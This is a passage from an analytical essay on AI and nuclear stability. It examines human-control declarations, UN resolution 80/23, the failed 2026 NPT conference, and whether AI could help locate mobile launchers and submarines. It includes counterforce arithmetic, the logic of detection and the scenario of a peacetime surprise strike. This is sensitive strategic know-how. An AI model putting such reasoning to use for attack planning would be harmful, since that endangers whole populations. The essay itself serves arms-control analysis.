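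The rule also leaves the quality of that involvement largely undefined. The Lima sentence requires "control", while Bessent spoke of a human being "involved", which a signature could satisfy. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, someone may approve hundreds of targets without being able to confirm any of them. Stricter checks would protect civilians whom the software had mistaken for soldiers, but not a launcher it had correctly identified.

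Bessent also put the rule another way, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This wording is potentially stricter because it could also cover what happens after a president gives the order. In the attack that Vaddi imagined, the president would be involved in the launch, but autonomous systems would then choose the targets. Bessent's wording might forbid that.

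A ban of this kind would give a rival some protection, because a drone that had to wait for a distant operator's approval would lose track of some of the rival's launchers, particularly if the rival was jamming its radio link. It would be the closest these US–Chinese exchanges come to limiting counterforce. But it would restrict only one method of attack, and the attacker could still fire missiles at positions that people had approved in advance. It also depends on reading a legal distinction into remarks from a television interview, and those remarks are too slight to support one.

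Both versions apply only to "major" actions, but much of the work of weakening a deterrent happens quietly in peacetime. Mapping patrol routes, for example, does not involve launching an operation. A military could also plant malicious code in a missile command network and classify it as intelligence gathering until it activated the code. Most of the damage to the other state's security would be done before a major operation began and the rule applied.

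### Whether Lima was a first step

The best defence of the Lima affirmation is Sullivan's argument that "you need to start somewhere", which holds even if the affirmation protects no one's missiles. The two governments could agree on almost nothing else about nuclear weapons or AI, but they found one sentence that both could publish, and this gave later officials something to build on. Sullivan told reporters that he was not predicting further steps, but said responsible nuclear powers ought to work towards them.

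In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. By September, they had also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the dialogue's next exchange was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

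A defender could add that Bessent's rule seems to extend the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. China would have been unlikely to discuss the wider rule if it had still been refusing to say that people should control nuclear use.

This makes the first-step argument plausible, but it doesn't show that Lima made the later talks possible. Much of the groundwork predated Lima. The Geneva talks on AI took place six months earlier, and CISS had been holding unofficial discussions with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes that the two militaries had restored high-level contacts after the 2023 summit. Xinhua's accounts of the September and November meetings do not mention the Lima affirmation. By 2026, AI had also become powerful enough to give both governments reasons to talk, whether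 or not Biden and Xi had made the affirmation in 2024.

The talks that followed the first step have covered an incident channel and a crisis memorandum. Both help governments avoid misunderstandings, so they continue the kind of risk reduction that Sullivan described. They might also help a little when a deterrent seems to be under attack. If Chinese technicians found an unfamiliar AI agent inside a military network, Beijing could ask whether Washington had put it there before assuming the worst. Washington might lie, but the call would at least gain time. Neither measure limits what either country may do to find the other's missiles. The only item about nuclear weapons in Xinhua's September list concerns Iran.

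The Lima affirmation had not led to any agreement limiting weapons by December 2026, but it would be unfair to call it a failure after only two years. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and did not sign their first agreements limiting strategic missiles and missile defences until 1972. Still, defenders of the affirmation can't yet point to a sign that the talks are moving towards comparable agreements, such as a published agenda that includes tracking submarines or interfering with command networks.

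In 2026 the two leaders adopted the goal of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for it. That plan is a possible opening to address counterforce. Nuclear strategists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side gains by striking first, and a serious plan for that would have to deal with counterforce. But the governments may mean something else. Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that they define the term differently, and Xinhua's account of Shenzhen lists it alongside trade, drug enforcement and online fraud. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the unfinished business that Reuters identified is about tariffs.

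## The 2025 UN resolution and the 2026 treaty conference

Nuclear-armed states made the human-control declarations of 2022 and 2024. In 2025 Mexico, which has no nuclear weapons, asked the UN General Assembly to demand human control from all nuclear-armed states. The Assembly adopted Mexico's text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. In May 2026 similar language was dropped from the draft outcome of the NPT review conference, along with a line about interference in command systems that went further than anything in the resolution.

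### What the Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of putting AI into NC3, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). Two paragraphs in its preamble describe these risks. One covers AI-driven decisions, which may leave people with less control, a distorted picture of events and less time to respond. The other covers weaknesses in the technology. AI can malfunction, be exploited or hacked, be trained on biased data, or "hallucinate" (produce false output that looks plausible). Both paragraphs end with the same feared result, the "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons".

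A deliberate first strike planned with AI's help is none of these. The Assembly was concerned with the "never" half of the "always/never" rule, which requires that weapons not go off without a proper order. It expressed no concern that a state might lose its ability to retaliate. The resolution's preamble opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use, and governments that want to abolish nuclear deterrents have little reason to ask for their protection.

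In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This is broader than both the Lima sentence and the 2022 three-state clause, which covers only "critical" actions. Despite the strong verb, the resolution is not legally binding, as Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, point out.

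In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges the nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to state publicly that people will keep control of any command system containing AI, and that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also invites them to tell other governments, voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", how they put this into practice. The preamble credits China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States with earlier statements on human control, so Russia is the obvious target among the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT.

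The Assembly asked for policies "operationalizing" human control as well as affirming it. A government that took this seriously would have to explain, for instance, what an officer must check before passing on a warning raised by software. That would help fill a gap in the earlier declarations, none of which defines human control. But other countries would learn only how the state handles its own warnings and orders.

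The resolution's last two paragraphs call for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures on human control, and put the subject on the following year's agenda. Mexico, which had started consultations in July, assured delegates that the text created no new process and had no budgetary cost, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that it had lost much of its ambition in the negotiations.

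### Whether paragraph 1 protects a rival's command systems

Paragraph 1 might offer more protection against attacks on nuclear command systems than it appears to. The Assembly demanded that human control "is maintained" without saying who must maintain it, or over whose systems. Suppose one country uses an AI agent to break into another's command network and corrupt the messages between that country's leaders and missile crews. The first country has then reduced the second's human control over its nuclear weapons, which defies the Assembly's demand if the demand is read literally.

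Some of the surrounding language supports this reading. The preamble refers to "exploitation or intrusion" and to "induced distortions" in the setting in which leaders decide, which could imply that someone is causing the distortions. Explaining its vote in favour, Zimbabwe said it wanted nuclear weapons safeguarded from "mistaken, accidental, or malicious" AI-related commands (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). If this reading is right, paragraph 1 would amount to a call for restraint against other states' deterrents, at least for AI-aided attacks on command systems.

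The rest of the resolution makes this reading hard to sustain. Under paragraph 2, a state meets the demand by publishing a policy for its own systems. The Assembly does not ask any state in the resolution to leave another's networks alone. A network's owner can comply by keeping its officers in charge and maintaining its defences. Zimbabwe's remark is just as consistent with the owner being responsible, since safeguarding a weapon is normally the owner's job.

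The preamble also lists intrusion among the "inherent technical limitations" of AI, alongside malfunction and bias. Switzerland supported the resolution but abstained on this paragraph, complaining that it confused general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI. Australia, which also supported the resolution, described it as a signal about human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country treated the resolution as a rule about attacking another state's command system.

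The literal reading gives odd results too. It applies most clearly to an attacker who forges a launch order, because that could lead to the unauthorised use the Assembly feared. It applies poorly to an attacker who silences the network, since the missiles stay in their silos and no machine has taken charge of them, but their owner can no longer retaliate. And if the attacker's officers supervise every step of the break-in, they could say that people were in control throughout, because the Assembly did not specify whose people it meant.

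Finally, governments rarely give up a military option by implication, and the ones best able to attack a nuclear command system did not vote for this resolution. A country that objected to such an attack could quote paragraph 1, and some of the resolution's supporters might agree, but it could not show that the attacker had accepted a rule against the attack.

Even the generous reading covers only command systems. It does not cover a navy's use of AI to track a rival's missile submarine, because the submarine remains under its captain's control until the navy sinks it.

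### Why nuclear-armed states would not vote for it

Disarmament resolutions go to the Assembly's First Committee, which all member states can attend, before they go to the full Assembly. The committee approved Mexico's draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly's vote on 1 December was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: Russia, the United States, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The three remaining nuclear-armed states, Pakistan, India and China, abstained.

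The preamble's paragraph on technical limitations drew less support than the resolution as a whole. The Assembly voted 104 to 7 to keep the paragraph, with 47 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

Three of the opponents, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, gave a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025). They said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications, then repeated their 2022 commitment to human control almost word for word. The Trump administration thus reaffirmed the US commitment about seven months before the national report of May 2026.

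The complaint about benefits is a weak reason for voting no. The preamble mentions benefits, though mainly in verifying disarmament. Australia also wanted more about AI's opportunities but voted yes, and Japan, which had a similar concern about balance, abstained. A general policy may better explain the American vote. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI in the same session, and Klare quotes its delegation as warning of "a global governance regime" for the technology. That policy cannot explain the French and British votes, because neither country opposed the broader resolution. They probably objected to something specific to nuclear weapons, such as a demand covering whole command systems or the request to publish how these work. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution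 can create.

Russia's delegate made a fuller case, calling the initiative premature because states had not agreed what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to many interpretations. This criticism is fair and applies to every declaration described so far, but it is also a reason to work on definitions, as paragraph 3 of the resolution encouraged.

Russia also thought it counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from "the broader context of strategic stability". The resolution does leave out part of that context: threats to each side's nuclear forces. But Russia wanted the wider discussion to take place mainly among nuclear-armed states, and did not offer in its statement to limit anything itself.

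China's abstention is the most informative, because the resolution's preamble quotes the sentence that Xi and Biden had affirmed in Lima a year earlier. China found "commendable elements" in the draft but objected that some paragraphs overemphasised the risks of military AI and "touch upon sensitive issues such as nuclear command control and communication systems", according to UN Transcripts. The resolution thus extends to the systems that carry leaders' orders, which supports the guess that China could accept the Lima sentence because it was narrow.

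A state that fears a disarming attack has good reason to keep its command system secret. Publishing a detailed account of how orders reach its missile crews would reassure other countries about accidental launch, but it would also help an enemy work out where to cut the connection. The Assembly allowed for this with the words "without prejudice to national security", although the exception also lets a government publish almost nothing. So openness about command systems reduces one of AI's two nuclear dangers but can make the other worse.

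India's position (2025) was similar to China's. It stated that people would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons and accepted that AI in NC3 "raises questions". But it abstained because it thought that the subject needed more discussion, that AI might improve command systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan also affirmed human control and abstained, but it wanted a text with wider coverage. Israel and North Korea are not on Reaching Critical Will's list of states that explained their votes.

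Six nuclear-armed states had said publicly that people would decide on nuclear use, yet all six declined to vote for a UN text demanding human control. This does not show that they secretly want to automate a launch. A government that writes its own declaration can choose the scope, leave the terms undefined and decide whether to mention the subject again. In the Assembly, 118 other governments had a say in the scope and put the subject back on the agenda. Votes in favour also need careful reading, since a demand for human control of nuclear weapons places no constraint on a country that has none.

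### The language that disappeared in May 2026

The NPT's members met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 for their five-yearly review of the treaty. Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, presided and circulated a first draft of the outcome document early to leave time for negotiation.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes two passages in that draft which bear on AI, one on maintaining human control over nuclear weapons and one on reducing the risks that arise where nuclear weapons and emerging technologies intersect. These risks included entanglement between conventional and nuclear forces, and "interference in communications and command and control". Forces are entangled when nuclear and conventional units share bases, satellites or networks, so that an attack on one kind also damages the other. For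 example, an air force that bombs a radar to protect its aircraft might disable a system that also warns of nuclear attack.

The second passage came closer to protecting other states' deterrents than any of the texts from 2022 to 2025. It treated interference with command systems as a danger in its own right, whereas resolution 80/23 only implies this danger through a passive verb. It also recognised that conventional forces can create nuclear risks.

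Even so, the passage referred to "measures", which could mean a hotline, a seminar or a ban. A government could reduce the risk of interference by strengthening its own networks while continuing to probe a rival's. Adopting the draft would therefore not have produced a pledge of restraint, but it would have given a worried state agreed language to cite when asking for one.

The final version omitted both passages. Its only reference to technology was a mention of discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, among other steps to build confidence. This even-handed phrasing is close to what France, the United Kingdom and the United States had wanted in October, but that does not show that they wrote it.

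It is not clear who objected to the two passages. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove wording that would have committed them to specific steps to reduce the number and importance of their nuclear weapons, but it does not list AI among the subjects affected. Russia may plausibly have objected to the human-control passage, since it had argued in October that the term had no agreed meaning. The other four had less reason to oppose it, since each had affirmed human control in some form. Any state that values the option of attacking command systems had a motive to oppose the passage on interference, but this does not show that any state did so.

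The two passages on AI and command systems may also have been cut because Viet was trying to keep the document short and free of wording that might prolong the negotiations. It shrank from 13 pages to eight, losing references to no first use and to a successor to the New START treaty on US and Russian strategic weapons, as well as criticism of states that were expanding their arsenals. Compared with those, the two passages may not have seemed worth arguing over.

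The conference failed for a different reason. According to diplomats who spoke to Flatoff and Kimball anonymously, the United States insisted on keeping a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward for adoption. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

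The draft had already lost its language on human control and interference before the conference collapsed. The American delegate said that his country had been ready to accept the final version, so a successful conference would have produced a document without either passage.

The failed draft included a useful provision that would have set aside time at the next review conference, not due until 2031, for governments to question the five nuclear-weapon states in person about their national reports. A country without nuclear weapons could have asked the United States what "in the loop" requires of an officer, or asked any of the five whether its promises cover other states' command systems.

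### The follow-up at the General Assembly

In paragraph 4 of resolution 80/23, the Assembly placed an item with the same title on the provisional agenda of its 81st session, which opened in September 2026. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States asked for votes on the resolution or its paragraphs. In the First Committee, China abstained on paragraph 4, while Pakistan voted for it. The full Assembly kept the paragraph by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.

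An agenda item lets governments debate the issue and propose a new text, but it does not oblige them to adopt one. It remains unclear what the Assembly did with the item in autumn 2026.

The comments from 2025 give some idea of what a revised text might have contained. Switzerland wanted more detail on how to ensure human control of nuclear weapons in particular, and on how follow-up work should proceed. Egypt wanted a scientific discussion of AI across "the entire lifecycle of nuclear weapons". Both states' suggestions would improve the rules for a state's own arsenal. To protect other states' arsenals, a sponsor would have to restore the wording on interference that negotiators had dropped in May, and make interference something states agree not to do rather than a risk to be discussed.

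## Finding mobile missiles and submarines with AI

None of the texts described so far restricts the search for another state's nuclear weapons. An attacker already knows where a rival's silos and airfields are, so it has to search for missiles on trucks and submarines. Russia and China have both. Britain has only submarines. The United States has submarines but no missile trucks, and Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours this was because the idea of nuclear weapons driving around American cities was politically unworkable. These forces survive by staying hidden, and AI could make them easier to find.

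### Mobile launchers

The crew of a mobile launcher hides the truck under netting, under a bridge or in a tunnel, then drives to a new hiding place before anyone can attack the old one. This worked well in the 1991 Gulf War. Loss recounts that the American-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, but an official survey afterwards could not confirm any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that resembled launchers on radar and infrared sensors.

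Sensors have improved greatly since then. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed picture from the echoes that a satellite or drone collects as it moves, and it works at night and through cloud. Ordinary photographs are easier to interpret but need daylight and clear skies. Another kind of radar detects moving vehicles. AI can help analysts work through the results.

Engineers can train a program on pictures of launchers until it recognises them in new images. Many pictures are available because China parades its launchers through Beijing. Software can also compare two images of the same place and mark what has changed, such as fresh tyre tracks leading into a wood, so that analysts need to study only the differences. It can also combine sources, so if an intercepted radio message suggests that a missile unit has left its base, the program can search the nearby roads first.

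Combining sources matters because launchers are rare. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among a million ordinary trucks, and a program that analyzes images classifies 99% of each correctly. It will find 99 of the launchers, but it will also flag about 10,000 trucks, far too many to attack. If analysts also require a match from a second source that is equally accurate and independent of the images, the list shrinks to 98 launchers and about 100 trucks.

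*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 paper from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, reported that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in using AI to find mobile missiles.

Loss doubted in 2019 that AI would be good enough to find mobile launchers because, with few pictures of launchers to train on and a vast number of other vehicles, a program could score well by almost never reporting a launcher. Image recognition has improved so much since then that this objection is now much weaker. Two of Loss's other points hold up better. The side that is hiding can change how its launchers look or plant misleading data for the other side to train on. And nobody can test the software against a real enemy's launchers in wartime conditions without risking a nuclear war.

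### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to find than missile trucks. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic waves, so navies depend mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it on the way, and commercial shipping is making the background noisier. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that, according to Winter-Levy, nuclear-powered submarines sometimes collide underwater.

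AI could help by finding faint patterns in recordings that a human operator would hear only as noise. Software could then check those sounds against other weak clues. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and its movement may leave a very small surface wake that a radar satellite can detect. No single clue proves much, but several from the same place at the same time might justify sending an underwater drone to investigate. This is the same principle as with the trucks, but every clue is weaker and the search area is tens of millions of square miles.

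Even without modern AI, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. In some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). The Soviet Union eventually built quieter submarines. The security of submarines has therefore varied with technology and geography, and a country can restore it after a period of vulnerability.

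An Australian National University project concluded in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) that missile submarines were likely to lose their advantages within 30 years. More recent studies are more reassuring. Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) points out that a navy can also use the sensors and drones used to hunt submarines to protect its own missile submarines. This helps Russia and China in particular, because their submarines generally stay close to home.

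In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. The only real improvement came from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, and that improvement was incremental. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable today. The technologies most often named as threats were therefore not yet on course to fulfil the Australian forecast, though this does not refute the forecast, which looked ahead to about 2050.

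### How many warheads would survive

A simple calculation shows what better detection is worth to an attacker. Suppose a state has N mobile launchers, each carrying one missile with one warhead. The attacker finds each launcher with probability p and, having found it, destroys it with probability k. The defender fires every missile that survives, and the attacker's missile defences intercept each warhead with probability m. The number of warheads that the attacker should expect to arrive is then:

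N(1 − pk)(1 − m)

Here pk is the chance that the attacker finds and destroys a given launcher, so 1 − pk is the chance that the launcher survives.

If a state has 100 launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker with no missile defence (m = 0) finds half of them (p = 0.5) and destroys 90% of those it finds (k = 0.9), the attacker should expect 55 warheads to arrive. Raising p to 0.9 cuts this to 19, and raising it to 0.99 cuts it to about 11. Better detection cannot reduce the number much further, because an attacker who found every launcher would still fail to destroy one in ten.

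Strategists have argued for decades over whether the difference between 55 and 11 matters. Winter-Levy described the dominant view among academics, that even a handful of nuclear explosions would be so terrible that no sane leader would risk them. Supporters of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If they are right, an attacker could value every improvement in p, even one that left it far from safe.

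Destroying all 100 launchers is much harder. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none survives at a p of 0.99 is 0.891 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 100,000. The attacker could improve those odds by firing two warheads at every launcher it found. If the two shots succeed or fail independently, k rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the expected number of arriving warheads falls to two, and the chance that no launcher survives rises to about 13%.

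But the outcomes would probably not be independent. A decoy that fools the software in one valley will fool it in the next, and jamming a few satellites could hide dozens of launchers at once. If a launcher has driven away, the second warhead will miss for the same reason as the first. These shared failures leave the average number of surviving missiles unchanged but make extreme results much more likely. In the most extreme case, the attacker's detection system finds either all 100 launchers or none, and its weapons destroy either everything it found or nothing. With p at 0.99 and k at 0.9 as before, the expected number of surviving missiles is still 11, but the attacker has an 89% chance of destroying the whole force and an 11% chance of facing all 100 missiles.

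A real attack would fall somewhere between these cases, and the attacker would not know where. Exercises can show how often a weapon hits a truck in the desert, but they can't show whether one hidden flaw would ruin the entire attack. This uncertainty protects the defender only if the attacker's leaders recognise it. An adviser who had seen the software succeed in a hundred simulations might not tell them that every simulation relied on the same guess about enemy decoys.

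Missile defence that is nearly useless against an intact arsenal could be quite effective against the missiles left after a successful hunt. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale, 2026), a longer version of the argument in AI Frontiers, puts the current American force at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If the defenders could divide those interceptors evenly among real warheads, about 31 of 55 warheads would get through, but only about three of 19 and, on average, fewer than one of 11, so m is not a fixed number.

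Decoys would make this defense much less effective. If each of those 11 missiles released ten convincing decoys along with its warhead, the 44 interceptors would face 121 objects, and about nine warheads would get through. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it would need reliable data on what the decoys look like, and the other side has good reason to hide or falsify that data during its missile tests.

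The United States is nevertheless trying to raise m with Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that Donald Trump announced in January 2025. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) estimate that its space-based part could require several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an upfront cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. They consider it a poor choice because Russia and China could easily obtain effective countermeasures.

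A human-control declaration does not limit p, k or m. The value of p depends on satellites, sensors and software, k on the speed and accuracy of the attacker's weapons, and m on the attacker's interceptors. The calculation starts after the attack has been ordered, so the same number of warheads would arrive whether a president or a computer gave the order. Other kinds of agreement can affect these numbers. The US–Soviet treaty of 1972 held down m by limiting missile defences, and Pimpale suggests that a future treaty could also hold down p by capping satellite constellations.

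### Two attempts to model real arsenals

In 2017, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy, using unclassified models of weapons and a geographical analysis of North Korea. According to the Belfer Center's summary, they found that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo (k) rose from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% by 2017, thanks to better missile guidance and more precise knowledge of the submarine's own position. They concluded that a plausible strike could eliminate even 200 silos. By the arithmetic above, one warhead per silo would leave about 20 of the 200 intact, two would leave about two, and three would leave fewer than one, again assuming independent shots. So the conclusion depends on the attacker having enough warheads to aim more than one at each silo.

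Loss reports on a study of how much of North Korea's road network American sensors could cover. It found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Adding eight drones, four outside North Korean airspace and four inside it, would continuously cover about 97%.

Road coverage is not the same as p, however. Fifty passes a day means one about every 29 minutes, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel about 19 kilometres between passes. Drones would close most of that gap, but only if they survived over enemy territory. Once the North Koreans worked out which 3% of roads were outside the drones' view, they would also favour those roads for their launchers. The model also left out the recognition step, as Loss complained. If software recognised nine in ten launchers, p could be no higher than about 0.87, even with 97% coverage.

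The model therefore shows what sensors could make possible if AI supplied the missing step. Nine years later, 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026) still described North Korea's launchers as "highly survivable once dispersed to the field" and expected the country to keep most of its long-range nuclear forces on them.

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how well China could have retaliated after a first strike by the Soviet Union in 1984 or by the United States in 2000 or 2010. Wu found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" in all three cases.

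Yet nobody attacked, which Wu explains by China's very low standard for effective deterrence. In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu called this idea "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China did not need to be sure its missiles would survive as long as an attacker could not be confident of destroying them all. This fits the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. It also fits the history of the Cold War, when the United States succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines but never attacked.

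Better detection is most dangerous for a small force that relies on uncertainty. With 20 launchers instead of 100, a p of 0.99 and a k of 0.9 would give an attacker about a 1 in 10 chance of destroying all of them, compared with 1 in 100,000 for the larger force. If two independent shots at each launcher raised k to 0.99, the chance of destroying all 20 would rise to about 2 in 3. Lieber and Press concluded from the same logic that a treaty that cuts nuclear weapons without limiting the sensors and conventional weapons that threaten them reduces the number of targets an attacker has to destroy.

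China no longer has such a small force. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China to roughly double its deployed arsenal within a few years, from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. Wu's results for 2000 and 2010 are therefore a poor guide to whether China could retaliate now, but they are still evidence that a nuclear power can live for decades with a deterrent that might not have worked.

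### Whether AI will end the secure second strike

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, they argued that an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once, with almost no room for error and no chance to rehearse. Better software does not change how seawater absorbs radio waves. It also doesn't help much against command bunkers 700 metres underground, which an attacker may be unable to destroy even if it knows exactly where they are.

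Their other main argument is that the defender would respond, often cheaply. Crews can cover roads with netting or build vehicles that look like launchers. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Thomas MacDonald, whose work Lalwani cited, wrote a doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, on the contest between nuclear arsenals and the weapons that threaten them. In a later paper, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald concluded that simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect mobile missiles today, and that technical countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them into the near future.

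Govind Pimpale accepts that disarming a major nuclear power is currently out of reach, but thinks the main obstacle is money, not physics. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. If AI took over most design, testing and paperwork, and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000 while the missile's stayed the same, the side building interceptors could afford to outbuild the side building missiles. Cheap radar satellites could look for launchers and submarine wakes, while other satellites used lasers to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines.

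Pimpale supports the claim about costs with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, between a third and a half of the original costs would remain. To make their products ten times cheaper, the companies would also have to cut the cost of building and launching them by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale thinks such cuts are possible because some components cost far more than their materials. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. But the tenfold saving depends heavily on cheaper manufacturing, and the accounts provide much weaker evidence about that.

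Comparing only the costs of missiles and interceptors also overstates the attacker's advantage. A defender who can't afford another missile may be able to afford a hundred decoys. If a decoy costs $10,000 and the attacker has to use a $100,000 interceptor on it, the attacker spends ten times as much as the defender. Hiding missiles on the ground is also cheaper than finding them, because netting costs less than satellites.

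For submarines, the disagreement is about physics. Pimpale wants to make radar and laser satellites cheap enough to cover the oceans, while Sanchez found that space-based sensors did not really improve detection. If Sanchez is right, launching a thousand such satellites would mostly produce more unhelpful data. Sanchez was concerned with the near term, so Pimpale could still be right about later sensors. But a navy worried about lasers that reach 200 metres can send its submarines out under cloud, where Pimpale says the lasers do not work.

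Pimpale's better answer to the argument about countermeasures is that they protect only a defender who is using them. Pimpale's longer article imagines a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations and have only a few submarines at sea. Suppose 80 of a state's 100 launchers are in garrison and the attacker can find half of the other 20. If k is 0.9, only 19 survive, as many as if the attacker could find nine in ten launchers anywhere in the country. The attacker's submarines, firing from near the coast, could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 to assess the situation and order a response. A government can reduce this danger by keeping more launchers on the road, but it must do so before there is any sign of an attack.

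The threat depends largely on whether the attacker's technology improves faster than the defender can adapt. Winter-Levy accepts that very rapid AI progress could open a "window of vulnerability" before the other side caught up. Some defences are slow to change. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of America's first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AI uncovered a weakness in the design in 2032, the United States could not quickly replace the fleet.

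Under Pimpale's plan, the attacker would also have to put around 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and other countries would see them going up. The plan would take two to five years to carry out once a country had a sufficient lead in AI. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months, so that lead would have to grow considerably, or the attacker would have to move from design to deployment much faster than any military does now. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because a country with better AI can use it to develop the next generation sooner. Pimpale's forecast also looks too slow in one respect. It had AI completing multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, but by the end of 2026 leading models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

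A breakthrough in software alone would be harder to notice. Winter-Levy pointed out that if the United States suddenly became much better at interpreting the images and recordings it already collects, other governments might not know. They would see no new satellites and no reason to start buying decoys. This is the most plausible way for a large lead in AI to produce a dangerous window, because it does not require building hardware, which is slow. The attacker would still face the physical limits of its existing sensors, and its president would have to trust an untested program enough to start a nuclear war.

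On the evidence available in 2026, Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is stronger than Pimpale's for states with large arsenals, at least over the next several years. The technical studies of submarines and mobile missiles mostly support it, while Pimpale's scenario requires several expensive systems to work together at the first attempt. Their argument is weaker for a state with a few dozen launchers and no submarines on patrol. An improvement in detection that would barely affect Russia's deterrent could determine whether any of that state's weapons survived a first strike.

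### What tracking changes in peacetime

Governments respond to the fear of a disarming strike, whether or not anyone is planning one. A state can count a rival's satellites but can't measure p, because p depends on secret software. Military planners tend to assume the worst about what they can't measure, so they may take costly precautions against a capability the rival doesn't have.

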